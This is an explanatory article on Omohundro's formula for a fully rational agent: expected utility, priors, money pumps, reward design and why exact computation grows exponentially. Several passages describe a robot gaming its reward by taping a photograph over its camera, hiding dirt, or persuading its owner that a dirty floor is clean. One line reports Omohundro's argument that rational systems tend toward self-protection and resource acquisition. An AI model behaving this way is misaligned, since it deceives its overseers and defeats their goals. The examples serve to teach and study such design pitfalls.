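# The fully rational agent: choosing actions from a utility function and a prior, and why exact computation takes exponential time

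## The agent and the question its formula answers

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a fully rational agent is an idealised decision-maker that always takes the action with the best expected result, judged by its own goals and beliefs. Its goals are represented by a utility function, which assigns each possible course of experience a number for how desirable it is. Its beliefs are represented by a prior, which gives the probability of each course of experience for each way the agent might act. Economists developed the idea as a model of choice under uncertainty, and AI researchers adopted it as a standard for what a machine ought to do. In *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2011) wrote such an agent as a single formula and stated that the number of computational steps it requires grows exponentially with the number of time steps the agent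 has to consider.

### The loop

The agent and its world take turns for $N$ time steps, where $N is called the horizon. At step 1 the agent receives a sensation, $S_1$, and takes an action, $A_1$. The world responds with another sensation, $S_2$, the agent takes $A_2$, and so on. A sensation is the input the agent receives in one step, such as a camera image or a keystroke. The agent's history is the sequence of sensations and actions so far. Without a subscript, $S$ is the number of possible sensations and $A$ is the number of possible actions.

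This notion of an agent deliberately requires very little. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They count even a clock as a degenerate agent, one that perceives nothing.

The order of turns is a convention. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) puts the sensation first in each step, while other writers let the agent act first. In Omohundro's order, the final action $A_N$ comes after the final sensation, so it cannot affect the value of a utility function over sensations.

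### Expected utility

Omohundro's example of a system that needs this kind of reasoning is Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence. Each interception uses two missiles at 50,000 dollars apiece. The incoming rockets may have cost a few hundred dollars, and many would land harmlessly in a field. Whether to fire depends on $P(s \mid a)$, the probability of outcome $s$ if the agent takes action $a$.

Take some invented numbers. A rocket has a 10% chance of hitting a building and doing 2 million dollars of damage, an interception fails one time in ten, and utility is simply minus the money lost. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and add up:

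- Holding fire: $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-2{,}000{,}000) = -200{,}000$.
- Firing: $0.99 \times (-100{,}000) + 0.01 \times (-2{,}100{,}000) = -120{,}000$.

The system should fire. If the chance of a hit were 2%, holding fire would have an expected utility of −40,000 and firing would have one of −104,000, so the system should let the rocket fall.

For a single choice like this one, *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality* (2010) gives the general rule that the optimal action is $\arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$. Here "argmax" returns the action with the highest total, whereas "max" would return the total itself.

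A choice can be right by this rule and still end badly. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who notices an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, sees no traffic nearby and starts to cross. A cargo door then falls off an airliner and crushes him. Crossing was still rational, because he could not have foreseen the door, and rationality concerns expected success given what the agent has perceived.

### How a prior learns

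An agent that acts many times can learn between actions. Omohundro's agent has no separate learning component, because a prior over whole sequences of sensations already lets it learn.

Suppose each pull of a machine's lever wins or loses the agent one point. The machine is either good, with an 80% chance of a win on each pull, or bad, with a 20% chance. The agent's prior gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, so the chance that the first pull wins is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$.

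Now the first pull wins. Bayes' rule updates on this evidence by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so they add up to one. Multiplying gives 0.4 for the good machine and 0.1 for the bad one, and rescaling turns these into 0.8 and 0.2. The chance that a second pull wins rises from 0.5 to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

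The same number can be calculated from the sequence probabilities alone, without referring to good and bad machines. Two pulls produce two wins with probability $0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.34$, and one pull produces a win with probability 0.5, so the probability of a second win after a first is $0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68$. The probabilities of all the sequences therefore determine what the agent will believe after any piece of evidence.

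### Fixed lists and policies

Suppose the agent has two turns at this machine. On each turn it can pull the lever or wait, and waiting scores nothing. There are four possible lists of actions: pull twice, pull then wait, wait then pull, and wait twice. Each has an expected utility of zero because, given what the agent knows at the start, each pull is as likely to lose a point as to win one.

The agent can still do better than zero by pulling once, then pulling again if it won and waiting if it lost. The first pull is worth zero points on average. Half the time a second pull follows, worth $0.68 - 0.32 = 0.36$ points on average, so the whole plan is worth 0.18. No fixed list of actions can express this plan, because the second action depends on a sensation the agent has not yet received.

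A policy is a rule that names an action for every possible history. In much of the planning literature, a policy instead names an action for every state of the world. *Evaluative Cognition*, for instance, describes it as a global plan that prescribes the best action in each possible state. But an agent that has only its sensations may not know the state, so here the policy has to use the history. A fixed list of actions is a policy that ignores what happens. Russell and Norvig give the example of the dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball on the way back, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

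A fixed list of actions is enough when the environment is deterministic and completely known. Marcus Hutter points out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that one could then find the best behaviour in advance by going through all the possibilities. When the environment is uncertain, each cycle brings new information, and the agent has to take it into account when choosing an action.

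### The formula

Write $S_{1:N}$ for the whole run of sensations from step 1 to step $N$, and likewise for actions. Omohundro's rule for the rational action at time $t$ is then:

$$A^R_t(S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1})=\operatorname*{argmax}_{A_t}\sum_{S_{t+1:N}}U(S_{1:N})\,P(S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:t-1},\,A_t,\,A^R_{t+1:N})$$

On the left, $A^R_t$ is the rational action ($R$ for "rational"), and the brackets after it hold the history it depends on, so the formula defines a policy. On the right, the large sigma is a sum over every way the remaining sensations could turn out. For each of these, $U$ gives the desirability of the complete sequence, including the past, and $P$ gives its prior probability given the actions already taken, the action under consideration, and the rational actions still to come. The argmax picks the action with the largest sum. This is the same as the Iron Dome calculation, except that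 the sequences are longer.

The formula has no explicit step for updating on evidence. It uses the probability of the whole sequence rather than the probability of the future given the past. Converting the first into the second would require dividing by the probability of the sensations so far. Omohundro can omit this division because those sensations arrived before the agent chose $A_t$, so dividing would scale the total for every candidate action by the same factor and leave the choice of action unchanged.

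Each of the later actions, $A^R_{t+1}$ to $A^R_N$, is the output of the same rule applied at a later time to a longer history, so it can differ from one term of the sum to the next. The formula therefore gives two turns at the lever a value of 0.18. Reading the later actions as a fixed list, which the notation seems to suggest, would give a value of zero.

Because $U$ scores complete sequences, the agent can also accept a loss now for a gain later. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games in which a system is rewarded only at the end of each game, and only for a win. A system that maximised only its next reward would play very bad chess, and Hutter adds that rewarding it after each move for the pieces on the board would not fix this.

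### Where the formula comes from

Almost all of this predates Omohundro. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its modern mathematical basis. They proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, some utility function ranks one outcome above another exactly when the person prefers it (summarised in Wahde, 2007, *Utility and Rational Decision-Making*). They assumed known odds, as in a lottery. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, and the agent in the formula needs that extension.

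AI began with a different definition, which Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* traces to John McCarthy in 1958. Under that definition, an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. This is little help to a missile battery, which cannot guarantee that any action will succeed. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook instead used the "ideal rational agent" as its standard. For each possible sequence of percepts (sensations), this agent does whatever it expects to maximise its performance measure, given that evidence and its built-in knowledge. The performance measure corresponds closely to $U$ in the formula, and the built-in knowledge to $P$.

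Hutter's paper followed in 2000. It gives the whole sequential calculation, including the horizon, but Hutter writes that there is "nothing remarkable or new here" when the probabilities are known. His new contribution was the prior, which covers every computable environment. The agent that uses this prior is now known as AIXI.

Omohundro showed the formula in August 2011 on a slide headed "Rational Minds", with the time needed to compute it and the remark "The Formula for Intelligence!" The formula and its computation time appear again in a 2012 book chapter and in the 2014 journal article *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. These works are mainly about safety, and they use the formula to make "rational" precise. They argue that designers will have strong reasons to build approximately rational systems, and that such systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources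 unless someone designs them very carefully.

### What the cost means

Omohundro puts the computation at $O(N S^N A^N)$ steps. Computer scientists write $O(g)$ for a quantity that never exceeds some constant multiple of $g$ once the input is large enough. The notation ignores constant factors and smaller terms, so a program that takes $3N^2 + 50$ steps takes $O(N^2)$ steps. It describes how the number of steps grows with the input, which matters far more for large inputs than the speed of any particular machine.

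The growth is exponential because $N$ is in the exponent, so each extra time step multiplies the work. Suppose the constant factor is one, the computer performs a billion steps a second, and the agent is the smallest interesting one, with two possible sensations and two possible actions. A horizon of 10 then takes about 10 million steps, or a hundredth of a second. A horizon of 20 takes six hours, and a horizon of 30 takes about eleven centuries. A computation that took $N^3$ steps would grow only from 1,000 steps to 27,000 between horizons of 10 and 30.

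The figure is for what Omohundro calls a "straightforward computation". It is an upper bound for that one method and doesn't by itself rule out a faster one.

### In what sense the agent is ideal

A formula can define the correct answer without giving a practical way to find it. Russell and Norvig give the example of a calculator's square-root key. For a positive number $x$, the calculator should display a positive $z$ whose square equals $x$ to about 15 decimal places. This specification determines the right answer for every such $x$ but gives no method for computing it. The calculator could store an enormous table of roots, or it could use Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess and fits in a few lines of code.

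The formula for rational action is a specification of this sort. It defines the right action for every history, and any machine that produced those actions would count as fully rational, however it worked inside. A table of stored answers would work in principle, but Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for chess alone would need about $35^{100}$ entries, a number with 155 digits. There is no general counterpart to Newton's method for computing rational actions.

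Unlike the bare specification of a square root, Omohundro's formula suggests a procedure. If $N$ is finite and a computer can calculate $U$ and $P$, the computer can work through every case. (This is not possible for AIXI, so *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".) But the formula does not account for computing time. In it, the world stays still between $S_t$ and $A_t$ for as long as the agent needs.

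Russell and Subramanian distinguish perfect rationality from calculative rationality because real environments can change while an agent computes. A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began computing. Their example is a chess program that always finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. Choosing an action requires computation, which takes time, so in their view perfectly rational agents do not exist for any non-trivial environment.

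## Writing down the utility function and the prior

The formula works with any utility function and any prior, so whoever builds the agent has to supply both. It also makes the strong assumption that one of each is enough. People manage to act even though few of them could put a number on every outcome they care about or a probability on every event.

### Why one utility function

The usual defence is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, where a lottery yields various outcomes with known probabilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms that the agent's preferences have to satisfy:

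- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance $p$ of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance $p$ of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

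There is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery exactly as the agent does if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms.

For example, suppose the agent prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We assign the car a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that for some probability $p$, the agent is indifferent between the bicycle and a gamble that gives the car with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. If $p$ is 0.3, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3.

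Suppose a ticket gives the agent a 50% chance of the bicycle. By Independence, the agent is just as happy if a 30% chance of the car replaces the bicycle, so the ticket is as good as a 15% chance of the car. The ticket's expected utility is also $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Every ticket reduces to some chance of the car in this way, and the agent always prefers a higher chance.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves every choice unchanged. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities do matter, and a designer can get them wrong. In the missile example, damage of 2 million dollars made it worth firing at a rocket with a 10% chance of hitting a building. If the designer enters 1 million by mistake, the calculated average loss is 100,000 dollars for holding fire and 110,000 for firing,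 so the battery lets through rockets it should shoot down.

Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In the usual version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. Within each choice, both options include an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is 1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so no utility function fits both answers. Savage himself gave inconsistent answers when he met Allais in Paris. According to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017), he then revised them until they were consistent.

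### Where the probabilities come from

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, derives both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's choices. In one of his examples, a man holds a brown egg and a white egg, and somebody offers him a dollar if the egg he picks is good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. This inference requires that his pick not depend on the size of the prize, which is one of Savage's axioms.

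Another axiom comes from what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. A businessman wonders whether to buy a property just before an election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. So he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. This axiom plays the same role in Savage's theory as Independence does for lotteries.

An agent that satisfies Savage's seven axioms acts as if it had a utility function and a probability for every event, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro relies on this result when he writes that rational systems facing unknown uncertainties behave as if they had a prior.

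Savage mostly used the axioms to check his own decisions for consistency. If he found that he preferred $f$ to $g$, $g$ to $h$ and $h$ to $f$, he felt uncomfortable, much as he did when he caught himself in a contradiction, and he never found it hard to reverse one of the three preferences. He admitted that he could not really refute somebody who felt no such discomfort.

### Money pumps

A money pump is meant to give that person a more tangible reason. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash. A trader offers C for A, and the agent accepts and pays 1. The agent then pays 1 to swap C for B, and another 1 to swap B for A. It now holds A again and has 97 in cash. After 33 rounds of these three swaps, it has 1 left.

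No utility function could produce this behaviour, because $U(A)$ would have to be greater than $U(B)$, $U(B)$ greater than $U(C)$, and $U(C)$ greater than $U(A)$.

An agent that looks ahead escapes this particular pump, as the philosopher Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out. Once it holds C, it can see that swapping to B would lead it to pay for A again, and it prefers C to being back at A with less money. So it stops at C. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The agent holds A, and the trader makes up to three offers, ending as soon as the agent accepts one:

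1. Pay 1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. The offer before that is therefore really a choice between B and C, and it would take B. So at the start it is really choosing between B and A minus the fee. If it prefers A to B by more than 1, it pays the fee to keep A, which it already had. This time it loses the fee because it looks ahead.

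Inconsistent probabilities allow a similar trick, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. It will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends 1.20 to get 1 back.

Omohundro claims in a slide that an agent is vulnerable to exploitation if it does not act rationally with respect to some $U$ and $P$, and that competition therefore pushes systems towards rationality. On this view, competitors can benefit from exploiting an organism that behaves irrationally, and natural selection gradually removes the weakness. The weakness can last if no competitor is able to exploit it.

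### How far the exploitation argument goes

Thornley objects that no theorem proves this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems link axioms to utility functions and don't involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments do involve exploitation, but they constrain only the agent's probabilities. Thornley argues that Omohundro's own 2007 derivation overlooks Completeness and Continuity.

Incompleteness is the more important problem. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If somebody adds a dollar to one pot, the agent will take that one, which shows that it was indifferent between them. Now suppose it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If somebody adds a dollar to the egg, the agent may well still have no preference. Thornley and Gustafsson call this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has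 incomplete preferences.

The economist Robert Aumann called Completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes this remark and shows that, under suitable conditions, a family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. The agent then prefers one option to another only if every function in the family ranks it higher. Savage also considered giving up Completeness, but guessed that doing so would prove a "blind alley".

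A trader could try to exploit a preferential gap. The agent might swap the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either. It would end up a dollar worse off, although its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that the agent avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar. As long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, this policy protects it from every money pump of this kind without requiring it to have a utility function or act against a preference.

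Some other policies do worse, such as refusing every trade that is bad according to even one of the agent's utility functions. Thornley, commenting on *Why not subagents*, agrees that an agent with this policy ends up with less than it could have had. For example, it would keep the egg when offered the album, and so miss a later chance to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) therefore proposes a formal rule meant to avoid both sure losses and missed gains.

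Gustafsson replies that a rational agent should consider only the options it still has. Once the egg is gone, it is a sunk cost and gives the agent no reason to reject the egg minus a dollar. If this is right, the agent cannot rely on its later self to refuse. Gustafsson then builds a longer series of offers in which an agent with a preferential gap has to pay at the first offer to avoid a choice that might leave it even worse off.

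So the dispute is about whether an agent may let its past choices affect its present one. Gustafsson's principle has some appeal as a claim about what rationality requires, but it matters less to an engineer, who can easily make a machine remember what it has turned down. A better worry about Petersen's rule, raised by a reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is that the agent picks a plan when it is switched on and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. If so, the incompleteness affects only the agent's initial choice of plan.

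The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. This may be unwise, but the penny removes a risk, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss.

The axioms also leave out the time and effort that thinking takes. Savage deliberately pretended that "consideration costs the person nothing", and suspected that treating calculation as one more act to decide about would lead to an endless regress. Bales argues that meeting the axioms everywhere takes computation, along with design effort that might achieve more elsewhere. Meeting them also gives only narrow protection, since a swindler can cheat an agent by lying to it even if its preferences aren't cyclic. Bales points out that company boards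 survive in ruthless markets even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise concludes that maximising expected utility is not always the best use of limited resources.

Money pumps support a weaker claim than Omohundro's slide. Bales suspects that the money pump for Completeness does work against advanced AI, but still concludes only that the threat of exploitation will push such systems closer to maximising expected utility, mainly in situations that they often meet and where somebody is likely to exploit them. That seems about right, because money pumps give a designer good reason to remove cycles but don't show that every capable agent must have a single utility function.

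Even if an agent does have a utility function, this tells an observer very little. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may have got what it wanted, if it likes bananas best at time 1, carrots at time 2 and apples at time 3, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly notes that utility functions over whole histories can trivially describe any behaviour. The theorems show at most that some $U$ exists, so the designer still has to choose which one to write down.

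### A score for the whole sequence or a sum of rewards

With two possible sensations and a horizon of 20, $U$ has to score $2^{20}$ complete sequences, or 1,048,576. Nobody fills in a table of that size by hand. Most designers instead give each sensation a reward $r$ and add the rewards up:

$$U(S_{1:N})=\sum_{t=1}^{N} r(S_t)$$

Now two numbers are enough. In problems with the right structure, a sum also makes the rational action much cheaper to compute.

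The drawback is that a sensation is worth the same no matter what else happens. Suppose a designer wants an office robot to bring one cup of coffee and gives it a reward of 1 whenever it senses that it has delivered a cup. Ten cups score 10, so the robot keeps delivering coffee until the horizon. A utility function over the whole sequence can instead assign 1 to any sequence with at least one delivery. The robot is then indifferent to a second cup but might still bring it, so the designer should also subtract a little for each extra cup.

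Rewards can do this too if they depend on the history, for instance if the agent gets a reward only for the first cup. In the extreme case, the designer sets every reward to zero except the last, at step $N$, which equals $U(S_{1:N})$, so the rewards amount to a utility function over complete sequences.

A designer may also want to assign some outcome a utility of minus infinity. If every action carries some chance of that outcome, however small, then every action has an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. If one action avoids the outcome completely, the agent will accept any finite loss to take it. Savage observed that anyone who would risk crossing the street to greet a friend does not treat death this way, and that a doctor who did would be a nuisance and soon lose his patients.

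### Sensations or world states

Suppose the designer of a cleaning robot gives it 1 point for every step at which its camera shows a clean floor, over 100 steps. If the robot cleans, it earns 90 points on average. If it tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, which takes one step, it earns a point on each of the other 99 steps, so the rational action is to tape over the lens.

AI researchers call this kind of behaviour sensor tampering or wireheading. The designer wanted a clean floor but wrote a utility function that rewards a picture of one, and the robot correctly maximises that function.

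A better prior makes this problem worse. A robot that gives no probability to the photograph trick will keep cleaning, and after months of tests its designer may conclude that the utility function is fine. The robot starts tampering once it has learned enough about cameras.

The natural repair is to define $U$ over world states. If $X_t$ is the world state at step $t$, the agent chooses the action $A_t$ that maximises

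$$\sum_{S_{t+1:N}}\sum_{X_{1:N}}U(X_{1:N})\,P(X_{1:N},S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:t-1},\,A_t,\,A^R_{t+1:N})$$

The prior now has to cover world states as well as sensations. Suppose the floor is really clean on 90 steps if the robot cleans and on 5 steps if it covers the lens. Cleaning now scores 90 and covering the lens scores 5. The photograph cannot fool the robot, because the robot judges the plan using the beliefs it has before carrying it out, and it knows the photograph would hide the real floor.

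One can turn this back into a score for what the agent senses and does. For each complete run of sensations and actions, take the average utility of the world states that might lie behind it:

$$\tilde U(S_{1:N},A_{1:N})=\sum_{X_{1:N}}U(X_{1:N})\,P(X_{1:N}\mid S_{1:N},A_{1:N})$$

The score now depends on the actions. Two runs with the same pictures of a clean floor can get different scores because the robot covered its lens in one of them. Omohundro's $U$ takes only sensations, so it assigns both runs the same score unless the sensations also record what the robot did.

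This fix moves the difficulty from the sensor to the model. The designer must now specify, in the terms of the robot's model, which world states count as having a clean floor. If "clean" means that no dirt is visible from above, the robot will sweep the dirt under the rug. If the model doesn't represent the space under the rug, no utility function over its states can penalise hiding dirt there. If the robot learns its own model, the designer may not know which variable represents the floor, and a utility function defined on the wrong variable may make the robot clean the skirting boards instead.

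Relying on human judgement leaves the same problem. A designer might define a good state as one in which the owner says the floor is clean. This is a utility function over world states, because the owner's words are part of the world, but the owner now acts as a sensor. The robot can earn points by persuading the owner that a dirty floor is clean, or by hiding the dirt where the owner won't look.

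### A prior made of hypotheses

Savage's axioms constrain $P$ as little as they constrain $U$. In Binmore's example, Alice bets at roulette using probabilities that differ from the real ones because she feels lucky that day. Her bets are perfectly consistent, so they satisfy the axioms. The axioms require her probabilities to be consistent with one another but not accurate, so the designer needs another way to make the prior accurate.

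The standard method is to list hypotheses about how the world works and give each a weight:

$$P(S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:N})=\sum_h w_h\,P_h(S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:N})$$

Here $P_h$ gives the probability of each sequence of sensations if hypothesis $h$ is true, and the weights $w_h$ add up to one. For the lever machine, the two hypotheses, good and bad, each had a weight of 0.5. At step $t$, Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to $w_h\,P_h(S_{1:t}\mid A_{1:t-1})$.

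The worst mistake in writing down a prior is to give the true hypothesis zero weight. Suppose the machine is neither good nor bad in the earlier sense, but wins on every third turn and loses on the others. The agent watches other people play nine turns and sees two losses followed by a win, three times in a row. If it has only the two original hypotheses, it becomes 98% sure that the machine is bad, and it will never play. More watching won't help, because each update multiplies the true hypothesis's weight of zero, which leaves it at zero.

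Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1% on the pattern and 49.5% on each of the other two hypotheses. Every three turns, the probability of the bad-machine hypothesis relative to the pattern falls by a factor of nearly eight. The pattern's probability is 54% after six turns and 90% after nine. The agent can then pull the lever only on every third turn and win.

An initial weight that is too low does much less damage than a weight of zero. If the pattern had started with a weight of one in a million, it would have become the most likely hypothesis after 21 turns. This is a good reason to include many hypotheses, even far-fetched ones, as AIXI's prior does.

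### Actions as inputs

The prior also has to treat actions correctly. Since $S_t$ arrives before the agent chooses $A_t$, the probability of the sensations up to step $t$ must not depend on $A_t$ or on any later action. In symbols, the sum

$$\sum_{S_{t+1:N}}P(S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:N})$$

must come out the same whatever $A_t,\dots,A_N$ are. Omohundro's formula depends on this, because it leaves out the division by the probability of the past.

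Suppose a designer estimates $P$ from records of how people behave. People carry umbrellas more often on cloudy mornings, so in the faulty prior, clouds have a probability of 0.8 if the agent takes an umbrella and 0.3 if it doesn't. The agent sees clouds. Given the clouds, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 6, so the agent should leave it. But the formula multiplies these utilities by 0.8 and 0.3, which gives 3.2 and 1.8, so the agent takes the umbrella.

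Adding a constant to every utility should not change an agent's choices, but with this error it can. Subtracting 10 here makes the totals $0.8 \times (-6) = -4.8$ for taking the umbrella and $0.3 \times (-4) = -1.2$ for leaving it, so the agent now leaves the umbrella behind. A designer who sees such a change should look for an action that alters the past.

A prior can have the order of events right and still wrongly treat a correlation in past records as an effect of the agent's choice. Rain comes after the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, so the ordering allows it to depend on that choice. Suppose it rains on 30% of days whatever the agent does, but on only 10% of the days when people leave their umbrellas at home, because they check the forecast. Carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 2 points and getting soaked lowers it by 10. Leaving the umbrella at home loses 3 points on average,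 so the agent should carry it. But an agent that uses the 10% figure expects to lose only 1 point, so it leaves the umbrella at home and gets wet three times as often as it expected.

The agent went wrong by treating its own action as evidence about the weather. In $P(S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:N})$ the actions are inputs, so the prior has to give the chance of rain if the agent sets the action itself, for whatever reason. This can differ from the chance of rain among people who happened to choose that action. The same applies to the weights in a mixture. If seasoned gamblers play only good machines, seeing one play a machine is evidence that the machine is good, but the agent learns nothing about a machine by deciding to play it.

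This works as long as the agent's choices come from outside the world it is modelling. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out that expected utility theory usually makes this assumption, although a real agent is part of its environment. If another program has already read the agent's code, predicted its choice and acted on that prediction, the choice carries information about the past. Decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do in that case.

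### How finely to divide the world

The designer still has to decide what counts as a sensation, an action and a time step. Savage faced the same problem. In his theory, a person makes a single decision that covers every contingency. In his example, someone making an omelette must decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten. One available act is to break it into the bowl and have toast if it turns out to be rotten. Taken to its limit, this idea requires a person to immediately choose a complete, detailed policy for the rest of their life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that even planning a picnic or playing chess this way was beyond human powers.

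Savage applied the theory only to "small worlds", simplified problems that leave out most of what might happen. He could not say how to choose one, and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience. Binmore argues that many later economists forgot this restriction. He compares them to people who assume that the angles of a triangle drawn across the whole Earth add up to 180 degrees because those of a small triangle do. In a large world, an agent can't work out in advance what it would believe after every possible discovery, so it can't check that its beliefs are consistent.

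The missile battery shows the cost of a poor division. Suppose half of all rockets have a 10% chance of hitting a building and half have a 2% chance. If the radar can tell them apart, the battery fires at the dangerous ones and ignores the rest, and the average loss is 80,000 dollars per rocket. If the designer merges both kinds into a single sensation, "rocket", the battery must assign every rocket a 6% chance. Firing then loses 112,000 dollars on average and holding fire loses 120,000, so the battery fires at everything and loses 32,000 dollars more per rocket than it would with separate sensations.

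Leaving out an action has a similar effect. The battery could hold fire or launch two missiles, which together fail one time in ten. If missiles fail independently, a single one fails about 32% of the time. Firing one missile at a dangerous rocket loses about $113,000 on average, compared with $120,000 for firing two. An agent whose list of actions omits firing one missile will keep launching two, and its calculations won't show that a better choice exists.

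Savage found a subtler error, in which a small world passes all of his tests and still gives the wrong probabilities. Suppose a woman thinks that next summer is equally likely to be sunny or wet. Winning a convertible would be worth 30 points of utility to her in a sunny summer and 10 in a wet one. An observer studies which bets she would accept with the convertible as the prize, and treats "winning the convertible" as a single outcome with a fixed value. By Savage's formula, the probability of sun that fits her bets is

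$$\frac{0.5\times 30}{0.5\times 30+0.5\times 10}=0.75$$

Her bets can satisfy every axiom in a suitably enlarged small world, but the probability of sun they imply, 0.75, is still wrong. The error shows as soon as the prize changes. An agent that uses this probability will pay up to 75 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the summer is sunny, when the ticket is worth only 50. Savage thought that people were unlikely to make this mistake, but he had no practical test for it and called that "ground for caution".

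Finally, time has to be divided into steps. If a rocket lands 45 seconds after launch and the agent acts once a minute, the rocket may land before the agent can respond. Shorter steps fix this, but halving the step doubles $N$, and the computing time grows exponentially with $N$. Bales makes a similar trade-off for world states and actions, describing them coarsely so that expected utility is practical to compute, although the agent then misses some of the world's complexity.

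If the designer instead saves computing time by shortening the horizon, the agent undervalues learning. Suppose each pull of the original lever machine also subtracts 0.1 points. With one turn left, a pull is worth $-0.1$ on average, so the agent waits. With two turns left, the agent can use the result of the first pull to decide whether to pull again, and this plan is worth $-0.1 + 0.5 \times (0.36 - 0.1) = 0.03$. An agent that looks only one step ahead will never try the machine, however many turns it gets.

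## Computing the rational action step by step

Once the designer has written down $U$ and $P$, the agent can compute its rational actions by working backwards from the end of the run. To choose $A_t$, it needs its later rational actions $A^R_{t+1:N}$, which depend on sensations it hasn't received yet. The formula isn't circular, because each rational action depends only on later ones, and the last action has none after it.

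### Starting from the last step

The final action $A_N$ comes after the final sensation, so the agent can pick any action at step $N$. In Hutter's order, the agent acts first in each cycle, so a sensation follows even the last action. The last action would also matter if $U$ subtracted a penalty for each action, because the agent should then choose the action with the smallest penalty.

The last action that matters in Omohundro's order is $A_{N-1}$, and its formula contains no later rational actions:

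$$A^R_{N-1}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{A_{N-1}}\sum_{S_N}U(S_{1:N})\,P(S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:N-1})$$

This is a single choice, like the one in the missile example. If the agent solves it for every history it might have by step $N-1$, it knows how it would act in each case. It can then use those answers to choose $A_{N-2}$, and so on back to the present.

It is easier to keep track of values than of actions. Let $V(S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1})$ be the highest expected utility that the agent can achieve for the whole run, given its history up to step $t$. At the end,

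$$V(S_{1:N},A_{1:N-1})=U(S_{1:N})$$

and at every earlier step

$$V(S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1})=\max_{A_t}\sum_{S_{t+1}}P(S_{t+1}\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t})\;V(S_{1:t+1},A_{1:t})$$

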